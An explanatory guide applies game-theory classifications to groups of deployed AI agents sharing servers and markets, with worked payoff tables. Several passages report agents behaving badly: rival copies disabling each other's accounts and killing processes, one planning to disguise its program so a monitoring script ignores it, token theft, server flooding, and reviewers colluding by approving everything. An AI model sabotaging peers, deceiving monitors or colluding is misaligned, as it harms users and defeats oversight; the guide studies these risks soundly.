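# How to tell what game a group of deployed AI agents is playing

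## Games, payoffs and the names given to them

Game theory is the mathematical study of games, which are situations where each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Game theorists have named a few small games that come up often, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, after stories about people. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or placing orders. Researchers now apply the names to AI agents because many of these agents share machines, budgets and markets.

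The simplest case is a shared machine. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five service agents that ask one server for computing power. Each request makes sense for the agent that sends it, but together they exceed the server's capacity. In *ToolSched*, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran 75 command-line tasks at once on a machine with 4 GB of memory, and 11 of them failed for lack of resources. Preventing such overloads requires knowing what incentives led to them. The overload alone isn't enough to identify those incentives, because several quite different games can end the same way.

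### Two agents and a test server

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work for different users and run their tests on the same server. Each hour, without seeing what the other is doing, each agent either holds back and runs its tests a few at a time, or grabs capacity and launches as many as the server will accept. Game theorists would call holding back "cooperating" and grabbing "defecting", with no moral judgement intended.

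The two agents are the players. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In this example, each agent's payoff is the number of useful test runs it completes in the hour. The user's and the server operator's payoffs could be different, so it is always worth saying whose payoff we mean.

If the game is symmetric, meaning both agents face the same payoffs, four numbers describe it completely. When one agent grabs and the other holds back, the one that grabs gets T (for "temptation") and the other gets S (for "sucker"). When both hold back, each gets R ("reward"), and when both grab, each gets P ("punishment"). In every table below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

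| | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A grabs | T, S | P, P |

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, if B holds back, A completes 5 runs by grabbing and 3 by holding back. If B grabs, A completes 1 run by grabbing and none by holding back. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff given what the others do, so grabbing is A's best response to either choice by B. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both grab" is an equilibrium, because an agent that held back alone would fall from 1 run to none. "Both hold back" is not, because either agent could go from 3 runs to 5 by grabbing.

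The game also has an externality, the effect of one player's choice on another player's payoff. When B switches from holding back to grabbing, A loses R − S = 3 runs if A holds back and T − P = 4 runs if A grabs, and B's payoff includes none of that loss.

### The two incentive numbers

Most of the work of classifying these games requires only two payoff differences. The gain from defecting against a cooperator is g = T − R, and the gain from defecting against a defector is l = P − S. With the numbers above, g = 2 and l = 1.

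The letters g and l follow *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), where l stands for the loss from cooperating with a defector, which equals the gain from defecting against one. That paper normalises the payoffs first, whereas here g and l stay in test runs per hour. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls g, or T − R, "greed" and l, or P − S, "fear". These names are easy to remember because an agent may grab either to take something or to avoid losing out if the other agent grabs. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) calls them the "gamble-intending" and "risk-averting" dilemmas.

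If A puts the probability that B will hold back at p, then A's expected gain from grabbing is

p × g + (1 − p) × l.

When g and l are both positive this is positive for every p, and when both are negative it never is. When the signs differ, A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. That gives four groups (leaving out ties, and counting only equilibria in which nobody randomises):

| g | l | Best response | Equilibria | Named games |
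|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Grab, whatever the other does | Both grab | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock |
| − | + | Do the same as the other | Both hold back; both grab | Stag hunt |
| + | − | Do the opposite of the other | One grabs and the other holds back, either way round | Chicken |
| − | − | Hold back, whatever the other does | Both hold back | Harmony |

*Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population* (2021) presents the same four groups as the quadrants of a plane, but equates the quadrant where defection is always the better choice with the ordering T > R > P > S. This goes too far, because the signs of g and l don't determine whether R is greater than P, and that comparison matters a great deal in this quadrant.

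### When grabbing always pays

With g and l both positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if R exceeds P. The server numbers qualify:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent does better by grabbing, but when both grab, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), where the players are two suspects in separate cells and defecting means confessing.

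Now swap R and P.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here g = 4 and l = 3, so both agents still grab. But each agent now does better when both grab than when both hold back, and game theorists call this game deadlock. A server with plenty of spare capacity could easily create this game, since agents that hold back would leave that capacity idle.

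Whether R is larger than P can depend on what the payoff counts. When Zou and colleagues ran everything at once, 64 of the 75 tasks passed in 3,392 seconds. When they reserved each task's peak demand in advance, which is roughly equivalent to forcing every agent to hold back, all 75 passed but took 6,837 seconds. Holding back therefore gives the higher payoff if the measure is the share of tasks that pass, while running everything at once gives the higher payoff if it is tasks passed per hour (about 68 against about 39). Staggering the commands did better than either, with all 75 passing in 3,254 seconds. Zou and colleagues did not test mixtures in which some agents hold back while others grab, so their experiment doesn't establish T or S and isn't enough by itself to identify the game.

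Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, an essay about relations between states, offers a rule of thumb: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". It makes sense to ask why the players missed a mutual benefit only after ruling out Deadlock. The same applies to a log in which both agents keep grabbing capacity. Their choices can't show whether they prefer "both grab" to "both hold back", because neither agent ever gets to choose between those two outcomes on its own.

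*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) adds a condition to the definition of the prisoner's dilemma: 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this condition as optional. If T rises from 5 to 7 in the prisoner's dilemma above, the condition fails. Two agents that both hold back still get 3 runs each, but two that take turns grabbing average 3.5. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma under the simpler definition, but the operator should now aim for turn-taking, which is not unusual on a test server.

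### When the best choice depends on the other agent

Suppose both users need a large joint test suite that fits in memory only if both agents hold back. An agent that grabs can always complete 3 small runs of its own. An agent that holds back for the joint suite while the other grabs completes nothing. This is a stag hunt:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
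| A grabs | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

These payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Here g = −1 and l = 3. Neither agent gains by exploiting a cooperator, and both like the 4, 4 outcome best, but "both grab" is also an equilibrium. Holding back is A's better choice only if A thinks B will hold back with a probability above 3/4. If B is equally likely to hold back or grab, A gets 2 runs on average by holding back and 3 by grabbing. Game theorists call grabbing "risk-dominant" because it does better at even odds. The test for this is T + P > R + S, which is equivalent to g + l > 0.

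Oye wrote that only the order of the payoffs matters in games without repetition. This is true for naming the game, but the 3/4 threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs. If the joint suite were worth 12 runs to each agent, the threshold would drop to 1/4, and the game would still be a stag hunt.

The stag hunt is one of the coordination games, in which players do best by matching each other's choices. Often neither option is the "cooperative" one. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side.

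Chicken is what results if the server crashes when both agents grab. The numbers here are those in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*:

| Chicken | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A grabs | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

With g = 1 and l = −1, an agent does better by grabbing if the other holds back, and by holding back if the other grabs. In equilibrium exactly one of them grabs, and the one that grabs gets the higher payoff. Biologists call this game hawk–dove or the snowdrift game.

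Chicken, too, belongs to a wider group of games. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) lists it separately from anti-coordination games in which both T and S exceed both R and P, so that players do best by choosing differently. An experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, comes close to this with more players. Nine agents, each with one job and one last chance to finish it, chose between a server that could take six jobs and a server that could take two. In all 24 runs where agents using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had been told that the larger server might recover from an outage, and had then seen a record of a success there, all nine chose it. Six jobs got done, out of a possible eight, and the smaller server sat idle. This wasn't an equilibrium, because an agent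 that switched alone would have raised its chance of success from 6/9 to certainty. Someone who saw only the log, in which all nine agents made the same choice, might well guess that they were playing a coordination game.

### When holding back always pays

The last group is the dull one. Suppose that an agent which launches too many tests mostly slows down its own:

| Harmony | B holds back | B grabs |
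|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| A grabs | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Both g and l are −2, so holding back is best whatever the other agent does. If the agents grab anyway, the cause is presumably a mistake or a bad instruction. Oye also advises anyone who sees cooperation to consider harmony before asking how the players overcame temptation, since well-behaved agents may never have had anything to gain by behaving badly.

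Players' interests can also differ in ways that don't fit a symmetric table of T, R, P and S. In battle of the sexes, both players want to match, but each prefers a different match. For example, two agents may have to settle on one version of a library when each has written its code for a different version. In matching pennies, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so one's gain is the other's loss. *Quantum and classical correlations between players in game theory* notes that this game has no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

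### Why the name matters for AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among groups of agents into three types according to the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents that share an objective fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents whose objectives partly differ reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that people don't want.

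Their example of miscoordination uses two versions of GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. The researchers trained one on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

The named games fit this division only roughly. Both agents grabbing in a prisoner's dilemma is conflict, and so is the crash in chicken. The 4, 1 outcome in chicken is not, because neither agent could do better without the other doing worse, though the user whose agent got 1 may disagree. The 3, 3 outcome in a stag hunt is harder to classify. The strict definition of miscoordination requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, and these agents don't, since one can get 0 while the other gets 3. But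 Hammond and colleagues also allow for miscoordination between agents with a substantial common interest, which seems to fit this case better.

Whether mutual cooperation counts as success or collusion depends on the payoff to somebody outside the table, which T, R, P and S don't include. The prisoner's dilemma table above could equally describe two sellers, with "hold back" meaning "keep the price high", and then the 3, 3 outcome comes at the customers' expense. In an example closer to the test server, two agents assigned to check each other's code might both score well by approving everything.

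An operator who mislabels a game may choose the wrong remedy. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas better capabilities may make conflict and collusion worse. An operator who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for miscoordination might therefore wait for better models to fix a problem that they may make worse. Similarly, letting agents announce their plans may be enough in a stag hunt, but in chicken it could give the larger share to whichever agent first announces that it will grab.

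To find out from records which game a group of agents is playing, an analyst can take the following steps in order.

1. Decide who the players are, what choices they have, and whose payoffs count.
2. Choose a classification that separates the games needing different treatment.
3. Work out which incentives the records could reveal even if there were unlimited data.
4. Test whether the agents respond to each other at all.
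5. If they do, find out whether one agent's grabbing makes grabbing more attractive to the other, or less.
6. Estimate g and l from the agents' choices, using an explicit model of how they choose.
7. Check whether repeated interaction could account for the same behaviour.
8. Where possible, rerun the system under chosen combinations of behaviour and measure the payoffs directly, R and P included.
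9. Choose an intervention, allowing for the chance that the classification is wrong.

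## Defining the players, the choices and the payoffs

The test-server tables are based on the assumptions that agents A and B are the players, that each can hold back or grab, and that payoffs are measured in completed test runs. A real log doesn't specify the players, choices or payoffs. It is usually a long list of messages, transactions and tool calls (commands that an agent sends to other software), which the analyst has to turn into a table. How the analyst does this can change which game the agents appear to be playing, even before any statistical analysis.

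### Who the players are

There are at least four candidates for the player: the instance (one running copy of an agent), the model behind many instances, the user an instance works for, and the company that runs the instance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness (the software that runs its loop of planning and acting) and a scaffold (which gives it tools and memory). Two instances of one model can therefore have different options and goals.

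It helps to ask who could change one choice while the others stay fixed, and whose payoff that choice serves. In the prisoner's dilemma on the test server, A and B worked for different users. Suppose instead that one operator runs both agents and wants as many completed runs as possible, no matter which agent completes them. If both agents pursue that aim, each one's payoff is the total:

| One operator, shared payoff | B holds back | B grabs |
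|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Now g = −1 and l = −3, so the game is harmony. The server, the log and the number of runs are the same as before. If these agents keep grabbing, a likely explanation is that each agent's instructions mention only its own tests. The operator can rewrite those instructions, an easy fix that two separate users don't have.

Sharing a payoff doesn't always produce harmony. In the stag hunt from the previous section, the two agents' payoffs total 8 when both hold back, 3 when one does and 6 when neither does. If each agent's payoff is the total, g = −5 and l = 3, which is still a stag hunt. Two agents with the same goal can therefore settle on neither holding back, for a total of 6 instead of 8.

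Suppose each agent is instructed to be considerate, and counts a run by the other agent as worth a fraction w of its own. Then g = 2 − 3w and l = 1 − 4w, where 3 and 4 are the externalities worked out earlier. Below w = 1/4 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and above w = 2/3 it is harmony. Between those values g is positive and l is negative, so the agents are playing chicken.

Knowing who runs the agents allows a first guess at whether they share a payoff. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet in the open with no central authority. They associate misaligned incentives with the move from one organisation to several. But incentives can also clash inside one organisation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes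 an experiment in which researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. They had the same operator, but their prompts gave them conflicting goals, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's processes.

The argument for treating the model as the player is that its copies often choose alike. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game simultaneously, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, its agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time. If A and B always match like this, the log fills only two of the table's four cells. An analyst can measure R and P but not T or S, so g and l stay unknown. R and P may be enough for a developer who sets the behaviour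 of every copy together, because the choice is between 3 runs each and 1 run each. They aren't enough once another company's agent joins the server, because that agent can grab while the copies hold back.

Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude. A sensible default is to treat each instance as a player and note its model, user and operator. If the instances turn out to share a payoff or act as a single agent, it makes sense to redo the table with a larger unit as the player.

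### Reducing a log to a few choices

The next step is to choose a time window, list what an agent could have done in it, and write a rule that assigns each stretch of log to one of those choices. Tool names are a poor guide. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, a hobbyist, snats, gave five agents a command for drawing tokens (units of model output) from a common pool. Adding another agent's name to the command took that agent's tokens instead, and in one run an agent took 1,750 tokens from another this way. A rule that coded every use of the command as "grab" would confuse drawing from the pool with taking from another agent.

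Suppose each agent on the test server can hold back, grab, or flood the server by resubmitting refused requests many times a second. Flooding is realistic, because when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, they sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Suppose the server keeps running when both agents grab, but crashes if one floods it while the other grabs or floods. A's payoffs are below, and B's mirror them.

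| A's payoff | B holds back | B grabs | B floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A grabs | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| A floods | 6 | 0 | 0 |

This game becomes a prisoner's dilemma with g = 2 and l = 1 if we remove flooding, or chicken with g = 3 and l = −1 if we remove ordinary grabbing instead. The full game is neither, and it has three equilibria if the agents don't randomise: both grab, or either one floods while the other holds back.

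An analyst who merges grabbing and flooding under the label "grab" gets a table of average payoffs that depend on how often each action occurs. Suppose an agent that "grabs" in this wide sense floods 10% of the time, independently of the other agent. Then T = 5.1 and P = 1.62, so g = 2.1 and l = 0.62, and the game looks like a prisoner's dilemma. If the share is 50%, then T = 5.5 and P = 0.5, so l = −0.5 and the game looks like chicken, with the change from one to the other at about 29%.

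The opposite merger is just as easy to make. If the only record is an alarm that goes off when an agent floods the server, holding back and grabbing both count as "normal use". When agents grab in 80% of their normal hours, the average payoffs are T = 1.2, R = 2.36, P = 0 and S = 0.2. Both g and l are negative, so the same server now looks like a harmony game.

Merging two choices is safe if they give each agent nearly the same payoff whatever the other agent does. If the analyst can't check this, the next best option is to repeat the analysis with different cut-offs and report whether the signs of g and l change.

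Choosing the time window requires the same care. If A grabs in odd hours and B in even hours, an hourly log shows them taking turns, but a daily log shows only that both grabbed every day.

It also helps to read some of the raw log before fixing the list of choices. Someone studying Anthropic's three rival copies might well have listed only "deploy" and "wait" and missed the sabotage. One copy, using Opus 4.6, planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Any record built from those reports would also have been wrong.

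### Three payoffs that are easy to confuse

An agent's prompt contains an objective, its conduct reveals a goal, and its user gets some benefit. These can be three different payoffs.

A prompt can leave out things the user cares about. In Anthropic's example, "buy me new shoes", the user also cares about size, price and delivery date, but an agent might pursue only what the prompt says. On the test server, a prompt might ask for as many completed runs as possible, which gives the familiar T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose each user needs only three runs an hour and pays for every extra one, so that five runs are worth no more than two. The user's T is then 2, which makes g = −1 and l = 1. The prompts put the agents in a prisoner's dilemma, but the users are in a stag hunt, where both do best if both agents hold back.

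The goal revealed by an agent's conduct is the objective that best explains its choices. In the rewriting experiment, the agents were prompted to produce a program in a new language, but for long stretches they acted as if their aim was to keep rivals off the machine. Some later apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and arranged a truce, so even one agent's conduct may not point to a single goal. Conduct also depends on what the agent knows, so an agent with a good goal can appear to want the wrong thing if its information is bad.

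Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured part of this gap. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. Each employee's agent then pitched books and negotiated trades with other people's agents. The participants also ranked 10 books themselves, which gave the researchers a measure of their preferences that was independent of the agents.

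An agent's ranking of the books matched its person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so this is about 27 right, where a random order would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which may be fair, but it still leaves the agent wrong about nearly two pairs in five. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. (Anthropic also reran the trading floors with other models and instructions.)

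An analyst who inferred payoffs from these trades would mostly recover what the agents believed about their users. For a rough illustration, suppose both agents rank a swap as an improvement, and each is right with probability 0.61, independently of the other. Both users gain in about 37% of cases (0.61²), one gains and the other loses in about 48%, and both lose in about 15%. Real trades would probably go better, since agents are presumably more accurate about books that a user likes much more or much less. Even so, a trade that both agents rank as an improvement can easily be bad for one of the users.

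Asking users whether they are satisfied may not fix the problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier experiment, agents bought and sold employees' belongings on Slack, without human intervention once trading began. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a $100 budget. Employees represented by weaker models got worse prices and didn't notice.

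Which payoffs to use depends on the question. To predict what the agents will do next, an analyst should infer their goal from their behavior and use it to calculate g and l. To judge whether the outcome is bad enough to justify intervening, the analyst should give more weight to the payoffs of the users, the operator and any outsiders. The objective in the prompt can be a poor substitute for either, but it is usually the easiest of the three to change.

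### What to record

| Record | On the test server | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Joint choices | What A and B each did in the same hour | Separate totals for A and B can't show how often both grabbed at once |
| What each agent could see | The server load, the queue and any messages at the moment of choice | If B can see that A is grabbing, B isn't choosing blind |
| Timing | Start and end of each batch of tests, on one clock | The order of moves matters, above all in chicken |
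| Model version | The model, plus the versions of its harness and tools | An update can look like a change in incentives |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including anything loaded from memory | Two agents of one model may have opposite objectives |
| Outcomes for users | Whether the software worked, how long the user waited, the bill | Completed runs may be a poor measure of benefit |
| Events that changed one agent's situation only | A deadline for A's user, or a cut in B's quota | They help to separate B's response to A from a response to something that affected both |

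Joint choices are hard to record because holding back often leaves no trace. An hour without tool calls may mean that an agent held back or that it had nothing to run. Telling which requires a record of the work waiting at the time.

Ordinary logs also contain no direct measure of how much an agent wants something. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to share out resources among agents. If the test server auctioned its capacity, the bids would be useful evidence about g and l, though they would reflect the agents' valuations, which may differ from their users'.

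### What public records exist

Public logs of agents at work have grown quickly in 2026, but most follow one agent at a time. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers coding agents on the software-hosting site GitHub. It has about 50 times as many repositories (code projects) and 20 times as many tasks as an earlier collection, SWE-chat, which holds nearly 18,000 conversations from 707 repositories. Another dataset, AIDev, collects the code changes that agents proposed and the reviews of those changes, but not the steps that led to the changes. Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations from real use but released only aggregate figures. An analyst could search the public logs for cases where two users' agents worked in the same repository at the same time, but nobody assembled the logs for that purpose.

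The largest record of agents dealing with one another comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) uses its public dataset of about 2.4 million posts and 3.2 million comments from January to March 2026. Each record gives the agent, the time, the text and its place in the thread. Profiles add the model each agent reports running on. The dataset has no fields for prompts or for results to users, so the data show who replied to whom but not what anyone stood to gain.

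Records from experiments are much fuller. *AgBench* (2026) includes tool calls, messages between agents, timestamps and measurements of resource use, with up to eight tasks running at once on one device. *Agent Island* (2026) provides logs of 999 elimination games among 49 models, including private messages and the reasons agents gave for their votes. Because researchers designed the tasks in both cases, the logs are good for practice, since an analyst can compare an inferred game with the actual rules, but they don't show what incentives agents face in a real deployment.

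*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that public datasets differ in format, label detail and collection method. Many concentrate on failed runs, which makes it harder to identify a game. A collection of server crashes, for example, will contain many hours in which both agents grabbed and few in which one held back. For most real deployments, the analyst will need the operator's own logs and will have to ask for the missing fields before the agents start work.

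## Choosing a classification scheme

After fixing the players, choices and payoffs, an analyst has to decide which games to tell apart. The signs of g and l gave four groups. Game theorists have also produced catalogues with 15, 78 and 726 entries, and methods that split a game into parts instead of naming it. A scheme is useful for repairing a deployment if it separates situations that need different remedies, and if the analyst can use records or experiments to find where the deployment belongs. Most published schemes do only one of these well.

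### Ordering the payoffs

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer sorted two-player, two-choice games by how each player ranks the four outcomes, ignoring how strongly they prefer one to another. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) gives the counts, which take three steps to derive.

1. Without ties, a player can rank four outcomes in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. Each ranking by A can go with any ranking by B, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 games.
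2. The order of the rows and columns is arbitrary. Swapping A's rows, B's columns, both or neither gives four versions of each game, and without ties the four always differ. That leaves 576 ÷ 4 = 144.
3. It is also arbitrary which player is A. Of the 144 games, 12 are symmetric and stay the same when the players trade places. The other 132 form 66 mirror-image pairs, so 66 + 12 = 78 games remain.

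Allowing ties raises the total to 726. The stag hunt on the test server is one of the added games, because an agent that grabs gets 3 runs whatever the other agent does.

This catalogue separates the prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken and the stag hunt, which is what an operator needs. Placing a deployment in it is harder, because the analyst must know how each agent ranks all four outcomes, including R against P, and the agents' choices don't reveal that comparison. Measured payoffs are almost never exactly equal, so someone must also decide how small a difference counts as a tie. Rankings also omit how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. The two stag hunts in which an agent needed 3/4 and 1/4 confidence in the other are therefore nearly the same game in this catalogue, although one is much easier to fix.

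### Neighbouring games

In 2005 David Robinson and David Goforth arranged the 144 games in a 12 × 12 grid. Two games are neighbours if they differ by one swap of adjacent payoffs in one player's ranking. Each of the two players' rankings has four payoffs and so three adjacent pairs, which gives every game six neighbours.

In the prisoner's dilemma on the test server, A's payoffs in descending order are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Swapping A's two lowest payoffs gives P = 0 and S = 1:

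| A's lowest payoffs swapped | B holds back | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A grabs | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |

A's l has gone from 1 to −1, so A now prefers to hold back when B grabs. B still does better by grabbing, whatever A does. So in the only equilibrium, B grabs and gets 5 runs while A holds back and gets 1. Making the same swap for B too produces chicken, which has one equilibrium where A gets 5 runs and B gets 1, and another where B gets 5 and A gets 1.

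The prisoner's dilemma is equally close to two other games:

| Swap made for both agents | Result | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prisoner's dilemma | A charge or quota on grabbing |
| Lowest two, P and S | Chicken | A rule about whose turn it is |
| Middle two, R and P | Deadlock | Nothing, unless outsiders suffer |
| Highest two, T and R | Stag hunt | Assurance that the other agent will hold back |

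This matters when the estimates are noisy. Suppose completed runs vary from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 2, and the log has 32 hours in which both agents grabbed and 32 otherwise similar hours in which only B did. If A averaged 0.4 more runs when both grabbed, the estimate of l is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval is about −0.6 to 1.4, which is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Ruling out chicken with a difference of 0.4 would take about 200 hours of each kind.

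The grid shows which mistakes are possible but not how likely they are. If S were −50 instead of 0, the ranking and neighbours would stay the same, but no plausible error would turn this prisoner's dilemma into chicken.

Closeness can also help the operator. *Transmuting Social Dilemmas into Win-win Games* (Bruns, 2010) proposes using the grid to judge how robust an outcome is and how hard it would be to realign incentives. Suppose the test server's operator gives each agent spare capacity worth 2.5 runs in any hour when both hold back. R rises from 3 to 5.5, above T, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The agents may still both grab, but neither gains any longer by grabbing when the other holds back.

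Few of the 144 games had names until 2015, when Bruns named each asymmetric game after the two symmetric games whose payoffs it combines. The game in the table above combines chicken for A with a prisoner's dilemma for B. This naming system is convenient for analysts, who usually have to estimate each agent's incentives separately. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, use it to look beyond the few famous dilemmas. They warn that rules backed by punishment may help in some dilemmas but be counterproductive in coordination problems.

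### Sorting by best responses

A coarser scheme groups games only by the players' best responses. Peter Borm published one in 1987, and Marris and colleagues reached the same classes by a different method. For each of B's two choices, A may prefer to hold back, prefer to grab, or be indifferent. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 patterns for A and 9 × 9 = 81 for the pair. If we ignore the order of the choices and players, 15 classes remain.

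Eleven of the 15 classes involve some indifference, which has probability zero when payoffs come from a random draw. Without indifference, an agent has four possible patterns: always grab, always hold back, match the other agent, or do the opposite. These patterns are equally likely in the random draws that Marris and colleagues use, so the probability of each remaining class is its share of the 16 ways to pair two agents' patterns.

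| Class | Best responses | Combinations | Probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritan | One agent has a fixed best choice; the other's depends on what its partner does | 8 | 1/2 | Chicken for A, prisoner's dilemma for B |
| Dominant | Both have a fixed best choice | 4 | 1/4 | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, harmony |
| Coordination | Both want to match, or both want to differ | 2 | 1/8 | Stag hunt, chicken, battle of the sexes |
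| Cycle | One wants to match and the other to differ | 2 | 1/8 | Matching pennies |

These probabilities are a reason not to assume that a game is symmetric, because no symmetric game belongs to the Samaritan class. They are not forecasts about deployments, because payoffs in deployments are not drawn at random.

In games of that class, penalizing the agent that grabs can merely change which agent loses out. In the game that combines chicken with a prisoner's dilemma, B takes 5 runs and leaves A with 1. Suppose the operator penalizes only B for grabbing, by the equivalent of 2.5 runs. B's g falls to −0.5 and its l to −1.5, so B always holds back. A then grabs and gets 5 runs, while B gets none.

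It may seem odd that the stag hunt and chicken share a class, since agents want to match in one and differ in the other. The reason is that the labels don't count. Take the chicken table from the first section and rename the choices, so that "left" means holding back for A but grabbing for B:

| Chicken, relabelled | B left (grabs) | B right (holds back) |
|---|---|---|
| A left (holds back) | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
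| A right (grabs) | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

A gets more by going left if B goes left (1 against 0) and by going right if B goes right (4 against 3). The same is true for B, so each agent now does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt.

Grouping stag hunt with chicken is mathematically sound, but an operator needs to tell them apart because announcing plans can help in a stag hunt and backfire in chicken. The Dominant class similarly combines the prisoner's dilemma, where the operator may need to act, with deadlock and harmony, where the agents are fine as they are.

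On the other hand, an analyst can place a deployment in this scheme fairly easily from data, since it needs only the signs of g and l for each agent. Keeping the action labels "hold back" and "grab" also restores some of the distinctions the scheme loses. The stag hunt, chicken and harmony then become separate classes, while the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock still share one.

Marris and colleagues describe each player by one angle, which provides a measure of distance that rankings lack. The angle depends on the signs of g and l and on their ratio. With g = 2 and l = 1, an agent is about 27 degrees from the boundary with chicken, where l is zero, and about 63 degrees from the boundary with the stag hunt, where g is zero. The angle stays the same if the analyst switches from runs per hour to runs per day.

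The catalogues don't cover games with more than two choices per player. When two players have three choices each, each player can rank the nine outcomes in 362,880 ways. Marris and colleagues instead take two choices at a time for each player and classify the resulting 2×2 games. The game with holding back, grabbing and flooding contains nine of these, including the prisoner's dilemma and the chicken game that appeared when one choice was removed. *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) describes a free package that names the best-response class of any 2×2 table, although the package prints "Dominant" for both the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock.

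### Splitting a game into parts

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that any finite game can be split in exactly one way into the sum of three parts. In the nonstrategic part, a player's payoff depends only on what the others do, so it gives nobody a reason to choose one action over another. In the potential part, a single score for the whole group changes by exactly what a player gains or loses when it alone changes its choice, so the players act as if they shared a goal. In the harmonic part, the players' interests conflict and their choices cycle as each responds to the others, as in matching pennies.

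In the prisoner's dilemma, the nonstrategic part of A's payoffs is the average of A's two payoffs for each choice by B. Subtracting that average from each of the two payoffs leaves the part that contains A's incentives.

| Outcome | A's payoff | Nonstrategic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| A grabs, B holds back | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A holds back, B grabs | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
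| Both grab | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The remainder still gives g = 1 − (−1) = 2 and l = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. It is entirely potential, with a group score of 0 when both agents hold back, 2 when one grabs and 3 when both do. The best-known model of conflict therefore has no harmonic part. The harm is in the nonstrategic part, where A loses 3.5 runs when B grabs, which is the average of the two externalities (3 and 4) from the first section.

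Changing the nonstrategic part can turn one named game into another without affecting any agent's incentives. If each agent received 2.5 extra runs whenever the other grabbed, P would be 3.5 and S would be 2.5. The game would then be deadlock, but g and l would still be 2 and 1.

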